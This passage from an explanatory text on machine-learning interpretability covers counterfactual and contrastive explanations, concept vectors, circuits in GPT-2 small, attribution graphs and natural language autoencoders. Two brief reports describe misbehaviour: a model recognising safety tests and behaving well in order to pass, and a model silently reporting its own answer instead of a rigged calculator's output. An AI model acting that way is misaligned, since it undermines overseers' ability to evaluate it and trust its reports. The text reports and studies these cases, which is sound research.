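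Everything depends on how we measure distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much that feature varies across the data. Dividing by it makes a change of £1,000 count for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, tends to leave most features exactly as they were, which keeps the answer short.

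Wachter and colleagues showed how much the answer depends on the way the search measures distance and the values it allows. They used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, and asked what would have to change for the predicted grade to be average. For a black student with a grade average of 3.3, an exam score of 28 and a prediction well below average, a search using plain squared distance returned a race of −0.3, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When the researchers allowed only 0 or 1, the nearest solution was a white student with an implausible grade average of 5.3. When they also adjusted for the spread of each feature, it was a white student with a grade average of 3.4 and an exam score of 33.4.

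This method uses a foil, because the person asking can choose y′. But the answer describes a way to reach the foil, which isn't quite the same as citing what made the difference. Miller's definition requires the answer to include every difference between the actual and hypothetical situations, whereas the search is designed to minimize the number and size of those differences.

This method can go badly wrong with images, because the smallest change that turns one label into another is often a faint alteration of many pixels that nobody can see. Researchers already called such changes adversarial perturbations and used them to fool classifiers. Wachter and colleagues suspect that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real images, and think counterfactuals won't reliably explain image classifications until researchers can describe that space better.

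### What is present and what is absent

Doctors often mention symptoms that a patient doesn't have. If a patient has a cough, a cold and a fever, the absence of sputum and chills points to flu rather than pneumonia. Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, built a method around this habit. A pertinent positive is a minimal set of features in the input that would be enough by itself to produce the same classification, and a pertinent negative is a minimal set of features whose absence is necessary for that classification. When their network classified an image as a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative was a short horizontal line at the top, which would have turned the 3 into a 5.

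To find a pertinent negative, the program looks for an addition δ to the input x that minimises

c·g(x, δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ‖x + δ − AE(x + δ)‖₂²

The first term, g, falls as the altered input moves into another class. The next two keep the addition small and confine it to a few features. The last term penalizes unrealistic inputs using AE, an autoencoder, which is a network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs realistic images well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks an unrealistic addition. The search for a pertinent positive is similar, but it keeps part of the input and deletes the rest.

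The definition of g shows where the foil comes from. If sᵢ is the model's score for class i, then

g(x, δ) = max{ s_fact(x + δ) − max over i ≠ fact of sᵢ(x + δ), −κ }

where κ sets how clearly the new class has to win. The inner maximum selects whichever other class has the highest score. The asker therefore has no say in the foil, which is simply the class that is easiest to reach.

This matters in one of Dhurandhar and colleagues' own examples, in which they trained a network to sort a company's invoices into low, medium and high risk. One medium-risk invoice came from a registered vendor but was for a risky type of commodity. The pertinent negative was that the vendor wasn't on a list of forbidden parties. This explains why the risk was medium rather than high, but not why it was medium rather than low, which an employee might want to know. Replacing the inner maximum with the score of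 a class that the employee names would solve this problem, though not for pertinent positives, which have no particular foil.

*Explanations based on the Missing* also reports that experts accepted the pertinent positives for 90.3% of 45 invoices, compared with 88.2% and 86.6% for the positively relevant features from two rival methods. These differences amount to one or two invoices. The experts were also judging whether the reasons suited the classification, which does not establish that the network used them.

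*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that computing a pertinent negative is equivalent to computing a counterfactual explanation.

### Subtracting the evidence for the foil

We can also leave the input unchanged and measure how much each feature contributes to the fact and to the foil. Suppose a model labels a picture Crow, and its score for each label is the sum of the evidence from four features.

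| Feature | Crow | Magpie | Crow − magpie | Aeroplane | Crow − aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | −4.0 | 7.0 |
| Wings | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Black plumage | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −3.0 | 5.5 |
| No white patches | 1.0 | −1.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 8.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 | −6.0 | 14.5 |

The beak is the strongest evidence for Crow, but it is equally strong evidence for Magpie, so it cancels out, and the wings cancel out too. The whole difference of 4.0 comes from the black plumage and the absence of white patches, so these two features explain why the answer is Crow rather than Magpie.

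Changing the foil to Aeroplane, with the same picture and model, brings the beak and the wings back into the explanation. The beak supplies 7.0 of the 14.5 points because it counts heavily against an aeroplane. The wings contribute only slightly because aeroplanes also have wings. The missing white patches make up about 7% of this difference, compared with more than half of the first.

A counterfactual search on the same picture would give a different answer. Suppose that adding white patches to the bird would lower the Crow score by 3.0, to 4.5, and raise the Magpie score by 3.0, to 9.0. Then "with white patches, it would have been a magpie" is true, but it leaves out the plumage, which supplied 1.5 points of the actual difference.

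#### Projection onto the contrastive direction

In a neural network, the quantities that feed the final scores have no names like "beak". Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, found a way to do the subtraction anyway. Their method uses the last step of a typical classifier. By then the network has turned its input into a list of numbers, the hidden state h, and each class has its own list of weights w. The score for a class is the product wᵀh. To compare two classes, take

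u = w_fact − w_foil

so that uᵀh is exactly the gap between the two scores. The next step is to project h onto the direction of u:

C(h) = (uuᵀ / uᵀu) h

This removes everything in h that raises or lowers both scores equally, as the beak did for Crow and Magpie. The gap between the scores does not change, since uᵀC(h) = uᵀh.

The projection doesn't name any features by itself. To find out which ones matter, Jacovi and colleagues mask words in the input, or remove a concept such as gender from the hidden state, and then measure

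δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) − q_fact / (q_fact + q_foil)

where p stands for the model's probabilities before the change and q for those after it. A large δ means that the model relied on the word or concept to choose the fact over this foil.

In their main experiment, Jacovi and colleagues studied RoBERTa, a language model they had trained to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Earlier research had shown that such models tend to choose entailment when the first sentence contains all the main words of the second. When the researchers removed the information about this overlap, the effect was 0.433 with neutral as the foil and 0.006 with contradiction as the foil. So the overlap helps to explain why the model chose entailment rather than neutral, but not why it chose entailment rather than contradiction. Without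 a foil, they could have reported only that overlap matters for entailment.

They then studied a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Among all pairs of professions, removing gender had the largest effect for paralegal against attorney (0.804), followed by professor against teacher (0.225). Only 9% of the paralegals in the data were men, compared with 62% of the attorneys. This finding is useful for anyone checking the model for bias, and a comparison with a foil such as surgeon might not have revealed it.

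However, the method removes only those traces of a concept that a linear model can detect, and it applies only to the last layer. The model could have used gender in an earlier layer, so a small effect doesn't show that gender was irrelevant.

#### Weight of evidence

The crow table assumed that somebody had already put numbers on the evidence. Probability theory has a standard way of doing that. The weight of evidence that e provides for hypothesis h against hypothesis h′ is

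woe(h/h′ : e) = log [ P(e | h) / P(e | h′) ]

If a fever is twice as likely with flu as without it, the fever's weight of evidence for flu is log 2, or about 0.69. The statistician I. J. Good popularised the measure in the twentieth century. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues, 2019) applied it to machine-learning models, and a longer paper, *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021), developed it into a tool.

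The measure needs a foil from the start, since h′ appears in the formula. It also has a convenient relationship with Bayes' rule:

log [ P(h | e) / P(h′ | e) ] = log [ P(h) / P(h′) ] + woe(h/h′ : e)

The left-hand side is what we believe after seeing the evidence, and the first term on the right is what we believed before. A doctor can therefore see that the symptoms favour a rare disease over a common one, but that the common one is still more likely. In one example from the 2019 paper, a model classified a tumour as malignant because its concavity and compactness counted strongly in favour of that, although its radius and area counted slightly against it.

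When there are thousands of possible diagnoses, comparing the chosen one with all the rest at once would be uninformative. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues instead rule out the alternatives in stages. An explanation might first show why the illness is viral rather than bacterial, then why it is this virus rather than another. They tested their tool with ten machine-learning practitioners. Most used it successfully, though some struggled to understand prior probabilities.

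A more serious problem is that the explanation may not be faithful to the classifier. The formula needs P(e | h), the probability of the evidence given the class, but most classifiers compute only P(h | e), the probability of the class given the evidence. In the 2019 paper, explaining a network that reads handwritten digits required training a second network to estimate the missing probabilities. If those estimates are wrong, the explanation may be wrong about the first network. Even if they are accurate for digits in general, the first network may not use the evidence that way.

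Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, make this distinction explicit for lending. They measure how much one part of a credit record adds to the evidence about default once the lender knows the rest. If the rest of the record implies a 10% chance of default and the applicant's credit card use raises it to 20%, the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25, which gives a weight of 0.81. This weight describes how informative credit card use is about default. Sudjianto and Burakov don't regard it as the reason for a refusal, because such a reason has to account for the score that the lender's model gave.

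Their results also show that the weights do not generally add up to the total as they do in the crow table. Suppose a credit record lists the same missed payment twice. Removing either entry loses no information, so each has a weight of zero, although the missed payment matters a great deal. Among refused applicants in their simulation, the separate weights added up to between 0.74 and 0.88 on average, while the evidence in the whole record came to between 1.39 and 1.58. Revealing the entries in every possible order and averaging the results recovers the right total, but the figure for each entry then partly reflects the others.

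### Foils for language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The obvious foil is another token that could have come next. However, a formula can easily include this contrast and still produce an explanation that doesn't reflect it.

Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied speech translation models in *The Unheard Alternative*. When an English speaker says "I am curious", the model must translate "curious" into Italian as either *curiosa* (feminine) or *curioso* (masculine). A contrastive explanation identifies which parts of the recording led the model to choose one form rather than the other. To find them, researchers commonly mask part of the input, measure how far the probabilities of the fact and the foil fall, and subtract the foil's drop from the fact's.

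Suppose the model gives *curiosa* a probability of 0.90 and *curioso* 0.01. Masking the word itself reduces both tenfold, to 0.09 and 0.001. Masking the cues to the speaker's gender changes them to 0.50 and 0.40. The usual score is about 0.80 for the first mask and 0.79 for the second, as if they mattered almost equally to the choice of gender, even though the first mask leaves the ratio between the two probabilities unchanged. Conti and colleagues replaced the usual score with Jacovi and colleagues' measure δ, which gives 0 for the first mask and 0.43 for the second.

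The problem also occurs in real English-to-French translation, where the usual contrastive scores correlated at 0.93 with scores that used no foil, while δ correlated with them at 0.33. When Conti and colleagues deleted the 5% of the recording that δ ranked highest, the model switched from feminine to masculine in over 70% of the cases where it still produced either form of the word. Switches in the other direction levelled off at about 30%. The researchers suspect that masculine is the model's default, in which case the recording may contain no masculine cue to delete.

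Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used contrast to investigate the mistakes of text models. Their starting point is the difference between the scores of the wrong token and a right one:

Δ = score(wrong token) − score(right token)

Δ depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so it avoids the fault that Conti and colleagues found. Layer-wise relevance propagation then passes Δ backwards through the network, dividing it at each layer among the quantities that produced it, until every token of the input has a share. In one case a user had forbidden commas, and a small model wrote a comma where "and" would have been correct. The word "commas" in the instruction should have had a large negative share, but it had one only in a larger model from the same family.

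For many mistakes, though, Tan and colleagues couldn't find a suitable foil. They collected 926 failures on four standard tests and looked for the first wrong token in each. To qualify, a failure needed a replacement token that would put the model back on a correct course and whose score clearly differed from that of the wrong token. Only 17% to 41% of the failures on each test qualified, or about a fifth overall. Many of the mathematical errors that did qualify remained unexplained. For example, one model had to continue "1.4" as the value of 1.0175²⁰ and chose 0 instead of 1 as the next digit. Knowing which input tokens favoured the 0 doesn't reveal how the calculation went wrong. All the models in the study were small, so the proportions may differ for the leading systems.

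Contrasts between single tokens rarely match the foils people have in mind. Someone who asks why a model recommended surgery rather than physiotherapy is comparing two pieces of advice, each of which the model could have worded in many ways. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting phrases or reasoning steps instead, but leave this to future work.

Language models also make it unclear what counts as the input, because the text a model generates becomes part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes somebody investigating a false statement in a summary. The attribution scores are highest for words the model had already written, so the investigator concludes, without good grounds, that the source document wasn't to blame, though it may have led to those earlier words. Questions about the next token and questions about the prompt need different calculations,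 even when the fact and the foil are the same.

Users can skip these computations and ask a language model to write its own counterfactual, an approach that *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) investigates, but they then need a way to check that what it writes is true.

### What a contrastive answer leaves out

The beak and wings supplied 5.0 of the crow's 8.5 points, but the answer about magpies left out both. Someone who heard only that answer might expect the model to label a black cat "Crow". The difference condition is meant to exclude shared evidence, so the answer may omit most of what led to the output.

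Jacovi and colleagues measured something close to this loss. They replaced the hidden state with its projection and recorded how much the model's probabilities for all 27 professions changed. For biographies the model had classified as attorney, the change averaged 2.195 when the foil was paralegal and 0.528 when it was DJ (on a scale where 0 means no change). The contrast preserves less of the decision when the foil is closer, which is a problem because people are likely to ask about close foils.

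A contrastive answer also leaves out every other foil. For example, black plumage and a lack of white patches don't explain why the model chose Crow over Raven. A user could ask again with Raven as the foil, but the 27 professions allow 702 ordered pairs of fact and foil, and a language model's vocabulary allows far more.

A contrastive answer also isn't guaranteed to hold for other inputs, as the example of the bee without a stinger showed. Mittelstadt and colleagues add that the effect of a change can depend on its size. Someone who believes an animal is a bee because it has four wings won't change their mind on hearing that it has three, since it has probably lost one. But they may decide it's a fly if they hear that it has two.

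### One decision, many counterfactuals

Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income exceeds their debts by at least £30,000, and refuses an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £10,000. She would have got the loan if she had earned £10,000 more, if she had owed nothing, or if she had earned £5,000 more and owed £5,000 less. The bank's rule treats a pound of income and a pound of debt equally, so the rule alone doesn't determine which of these changes explains the refusal.

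A search that minimised squared distance in pounds would choose the even split. The formula that Wachter and colleagues recommend would choose income or debt, depending on which varies more among the bank's customers. Neither choice reflects how the bank treated her. Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, regard this as a basic tension in the field. They hold that explanations are almost never unique, and that one can always provide arbitrarily many counterfactuals.

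One reply is to give several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues themselves recommend. Their search easily produces a varied set, because different random starting inputs often lead to different solutions. Later work tries to ensure that the counterfactuals really differ. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a program has flagged a data point as an outlier, divides the possible inputs into regions and accepts at most one counterfactual from each. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) warns that the usual measures of a good counterfactual often conflict, and favours combining the output of several methods. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) likewise treats making the smallest change and providing diversity as separate requirements.

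The applicant is better off knowing about both income and debt. But a long list loses the brevity that made contrastive answers attractive, and she still has to decide which item matters.

Another reply is to rule out counterfactuals that aren't feasible, since there is no point in advising somebody to be ten years younger or to double their income without changing their job. This works well for giving advice, but it makes it harder to find out what the model did. In the law school example, students can't change their race, so the search would return only changes to grades and exam scores, and the evidence that the model penalised black students would be lost. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant, and under a feasibility rule every counterfactual would leave race unchanged.

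The remaining reply is that the applicant should state her foil. This removes the ambiguity when there are many possible outputs, as with the medium-risk invoice. It can also help with the loan if her foil is more specific than approval, which leaves the ambiguity in place. If she asks why the bank refused her when it approved a colleague on the same salary, income can't explain the difference, and the answer is debt.

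In a simulation by Sudjianto and Burakov, the choice of comparison affected explanations of refusals more than the model's errors did. They explained each refusal by comparing the applicant with people who had only just passed, either drawn at random or chosen because the model treated their records most similarly to the applicant's. Switching between these two methods changed the main reason for refusal for 32% of applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed it for only about 7%.

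One applicant, chosen because the change was unusually large, had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of her credit limit. The randomly chosen group was also using 53% on average, so credit use contributed almost nothing and the overdue account was the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, but they were using only 27% of their limits, so credit use became the main reason. The total gap in score was nearly the same in both comparisons.

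A detailed enough foil therefore narrows the answer, which gives considerable power to whoever chooses the foil. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that no procedure can pick out the one counterfactual a person needs, and proposes letting people query the model repeatedly themselves. They would still need some idea of what to look for.

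## The case for describing a model's internals in human terms

In Anthropic's safety tests of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour was 0%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a research team at Google DeepMind, the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers showed this by subtracting a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, which are the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The rate of bad behaviour then rose to about 8%.

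The main argument for looking inside a model is that it can give the right output for the wrong reason, and its outputs may not reveal which reason it was. Two models with different reasons will usually disagree on some input, so enough queries would expose the difference, but nobody can try every input. For example, a classifier might call every orange object a basketball. One photograph of a pumpkin is enough to expose this, provided that somebody already suspects the classifier relies on colour. People can learn what to suspect from a description of the model's internals.

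The other argument is that knowing the mechanism behind an output can help us predict what the model will do with inputs we haven't tried, whereas a contrastive explanation of one output may not hold for the next input. These predictions depend on the model using the same mechanism for the new input, which researchers have to test each time.

### Processing and representation

Gilpin and colleagues compare explaining a network's processing to tracing the steps a program ran. They distinguish this from explaining what information the network represents, which is more like describing the program's data structures.

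Representations are easier to study than individual operations because there are fewer of them. ResNet uses ten billion operations on one picture, organised into about 100 layers, each computing 64 to 2,048 channels of information per pixel. Researchers can examine a whole layer, a single unit, or a direction that combines many units.

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. Even if we can work out applicants' sex from one layer of a credit model, sex may not affect their scores, since later layers might not use that information. To find out whether a model is right for the wrong reasons, we need to know how the information it represents affects its output.

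### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, proposed a way to connect a network's internals to concepts that people choose. To study stripes, an analyst collects photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to the boundary between them, pointing towards the striped examples. The network needs no retraining, and its training data needn't include labels for stripes.

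The next step is to ask whether moving in that direction would make the network more confident that a picture shows a zebra. For a picture x, the sensitivity is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) is the list of activations at the chosen layer, and h is the rest of the network, which turns them into a score for Zebra. Suppose the layer had only two activations and v was (0.6, 0.8). If the zebra score rises by 2 when the first activation rises by 1, and falls by 1 when the second does, then S(x) = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4. The result is positive, so a little more stripiness would raise the zebra score.

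The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. It ignores the size of S(x), so a picture in which stripes barely matter counts as much as one in which they matter a lot.

Any two sets of pictures will produce some direction, even if the pictures within each set have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5, the average score for a meaningless direction. In one layer, the concept of dots scored high for pictures of zebras but failed this test.

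#### The misleading captions

It's hard to check a method like this because we rarely know what a network relies on. Kim and colleagues therefore built a test case in which they could find out. They added captions to pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and trained four networks on them. One network's captions were always correct, and for the others the researchers replaced different proportions of the captions with random words. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and its accuracy on pictures without captions would show how much it relied on the picture.

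All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs. For cucumbers, they relied on the picture more when the captions were less reliable. The TCAV scores closely matched both results.

The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel mattered to the output. People using the maps correctly judged whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. This is strong evidence against relying on the maps alone, but weaker evidence that TCAV would help the same people, since the study didn't ask them to interpret TCAV scores.

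Kim and colleagues examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. For grade 1, the network was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade, and it often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight at grade 1. A contrastive explanation of one patient's grade could also have mentioned the aneurysms, but it wouldn't have shown that the problem affected grade 1 as a whole.

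The method tests only the concepts people think of, and the direction it finds may correspond to something slightly different from the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues built a direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because the direction also represented suits and ties.

### How GPT-2 small chooses a name

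A more ambitious approach is to find the set of parts in a network that carries out a task, called a circuit, and work out what each part does. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the next word should be "Mary".

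The model has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another. To find the heads that mattered, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced one head's output, along one route through the network, with its output for a version containing three unrelated names. If this reduced the model's preference for Mary over John, the route was part of the explanation. They started at the model's output and worked backwards.

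They found a mechanism with three main steps:

1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to turn later heads away from "John" (S stands for "subject").
3. Name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary", the remaining name, and copy it to the output.

The whole circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the heads make the right answer less likely, and Wang and colleagues speculate that they help the model hedge and so avoid mistakes that incur a high loss.

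When the researchers disabled all the name mover heads at once, the model's preference for the right name surprisingly fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The name movers normally produce this preference, but the model would not have failed without them. Anyone who tested for causes by removing one part at a time could easily conclude that the name movers didn't matter.

#### Faithful, complete and minimal

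Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a good circuit. They measure performance by F, the average difference between the model's scores for the right name and the wrong one. For the full model M, F(M) = 3.56.

The circuit C is *faithful* if it performs about as well as the full model M when the researchers disable every other attention head. It achieved 87% of the model's performance, a gap |F(M) − F(C)| of 0.46.

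*Completeness* requires the circuit to contain every component that the model uses for the task. (This is narrower than completeness in Gilpin and colleagues' sense, which concerns how much behaviour people can anticipate.) Suppose a model has two separate routes to the right answer, either of which is enough. A circuit containing only one route would be perfectly faithful, but it would leave out half the mechanism. To detect this, Wang and colleagues remove the same set of parts K from both the circuit and the model, and compare what is left:

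incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

In the example, removing the known route leaves the circuit with no way to do the task, while the model still succeeds by the other route. If a circuit is complete, the difference between its performance and the model's should be small whichever parts one removes from both.

*Minimality* requires every part of the circuit to matter. For each head, there should be some set of other parts whose removal makes that head important.

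The circuit passed the minimality test, though some heads changed performance by only about 1%. It also did well on completeness when the researchers removed random sets of heads or entire classes of heads. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found incompleteness scores of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for the right name. A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful, so faithfulness proves little by itself.

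The scores also depend on how a component is disabled. *An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* gives the example of a component whose output is a nonzero constant. Setting that output to zero may ruin the circuit's performance, whereas replacing it with the component's output on another sentence changes nothing.

#### A failure predicted from the mechanism

The circuit tells John and Mary apart by detecting which name appears twice, so it should make more errors when both do. Wang and colleagues tested this by mentioning Mary a second time, in an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", before the part where John gives something away. The model then rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original sentences. The error rate was only 0.4% when similar sentences mentioned John again instead, so the extra sentence alone didn't cause the errors.

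This is the study's best evidence that knowledge of a mechanism carries over to new inputs. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these failures without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what happens inside the model in these cases. They predicted that the model would be weaker there, but their circuit doesn't explain why the model still usually gets the answer right.

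### The foil in the circuit

The name circuit is an answer to the question "Why Mary rather than John?", although it looks like a description of internals that doesn't depend on a particular question. Anything that raises the scores for both names equally cancels out of F, just as the beak cancelled out of the comparison between a crow and a magpie.

The way the researchers disable a head also involves the foil. They replace the head's output with its average output over sentences that have the same grammar but three different names. This removes information about which name appeared twice but keeps the information that a name should come next. Lipton's difference condition likewise leaves out whatever the fact and the foil have in common.

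A question with a different foil might therefore need a different circuit. GPT-2 small preferred the right name to the wrong one 99.3% of the time, but on average it gave the right name a probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which used the same task, reports that the model got 79.7% of prompts right. If "right" means that the correct name was the model's first choice, then in most of the failures its first choice was probably a third word, such as "the" or "him". The circuit can't explain why the model chose "Mary" rather than "the", because Wang and colleagues designed their measurements to exclude that question.

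Describing a model's internals and answering contrastive questions are therefore less distinct than they first appear. This doesn't make the circuit any less real, and a contrast is a sensible way to isolate a mechanism.

### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues studied one task in a small model, largely by hand. Later researchers automated much of the search. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports better trade-offs between a circuit's size and its faithfulness. But researchers can find the parts that matter without knowing what they represent. Single neurons are often hard to label because they respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons.

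In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic built a substitute for part of a language model. Besides attention heads, a language model contains blocks of neurons, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), that process the information at each position in the text. The researchers trained a *cross-layer transcoder* to reproduce the outputs of these blocks using millions of new units, called features. Training penalises both errors and the use of many features at once, so only a few are active at a time. People can often label a feature, for example as "Texas", by looking at the passages that activate it.

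The substitute is only a rough copy. For a small 18-layer model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. (The researchers tested it on prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so easy cases didn't inflate the result.)

To study a particular prompt, they then make the copy's output identical to the original model's by keeping the original's attention patterns fixed and adding *error nodes*, which supply whatever the features failed to reproduce. But nobody can say what the error nodes mean or where they come from. An attribution graph shows how the words of the prompt, the active features and the error nodes contribute to one another and to the output.

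A companion study, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), applied these graphs to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The graph suggested that "Dallas" activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital. It also showed a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

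Researchers can use the same graph to answer several contrastive questions. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model output other state capitals, so those features help explain why it output Austin rather than Sacramento. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it output things that aren't capitals, so those features help explain why it output Austin rather than, for example, Texas. A good description of a model's internals can therefore help answer contrastive questions that nobody has asked yet.

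The clearest evidence that these mechanisms carry over comes from arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the sum along one path and works out its last digit along another. Ameisen and colleagues found similar connections across all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When they suppressed the 9 in 59 instead, the model should have answered 92 by the same reasoning, but it answered 91. The account can therefore predict which part of the answer will change, but not always the new value.

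#### How much a graph covers

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that they can trace back to the prompt rather than to an error node. The *completeness score* gives partial credit by measuring how much of the input to each important node comes from something other than an error.

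Suppose the output receives 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature receives 75% of its input from a word in the prompt and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60. The completeness score averages the 80% and the 75%, giving more weight to the output than to the feature, and comes to about 0.78.

These made-up figures are close to real ones. One graph that Ameisen and colleagues present as representative had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. A version that used a separate transcoder for each layer scored 0.78 for completeness and 0.37 for replacement.

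Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less important nodes and count them as errors. For one prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87. The score fell to 0.83 with 137 nodes, 0.70 with 55 (the default setting) and 0.58 with 27. They then group nodes by hand to make the simple diagrams in their papers, which they don't score.

A high score doesn't show that the original model works the same way as the substitute, because the two could reach the same result by different mechanisms. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features and comparing the effects in both models. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are best treated as hypotheses, and their support comes from experiments such as the swap from Texas to California.

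Other researchers can now use the method. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a free software library that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

### Descriptions in plain language

Attribution graphs take expertise and time to read. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that such tools "don't speak for themselves" and introduces one that produces ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works.

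The tool consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards them for making the reconstruction h′ close to the original activation h, so a good description is one that preserves a lot of the information. The researchers report the result as

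fraction of variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − h′‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable, so the two models could have ended up using a private code. To check, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, reordered their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

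A bigger problem is that the descriptions often contain false details about the text the model has just read, and training didn't reduce the rate. For example, when the model read a passage about Korean historical records, one description referred to a specific chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring positions in the text were also more reliable. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading the passage, but they can't use this method to check a claim about what the model was planning.

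Even so, the tool has led to discoveries that would have been difficult to make from outputs alone. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. One such message mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the cause, because the descriptions referred to Russian before it appeared and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". This led them to look for and find training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

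In another case, researchers gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its internals suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this. Someone who saw only the output might reasonably have assumed the calculator had returned 491.

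In Gilpin and colleagues' terms, a natural language autoencoder explains a representation. It describes what one activation contains but doesn't show how later layers use it, so the researchers also needed the graph. They can also test a description by editing it. They changed a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, converted the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. The model's rhyme changed about half the time.

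### What these descriptions leave out

Some labels fit only part of what a component does. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", but found no feature that was active on all of them. A label such as "say 'during'" would therefore have been too broad for any feature they found. They also mistook a feature that detects a 6 plus a 9 for one that represents sums ending in 5. They noticed the mistake because they could check every two-digit sum. A mistaken label for a feature involved in refusing harmful requests would be much harder to catch.

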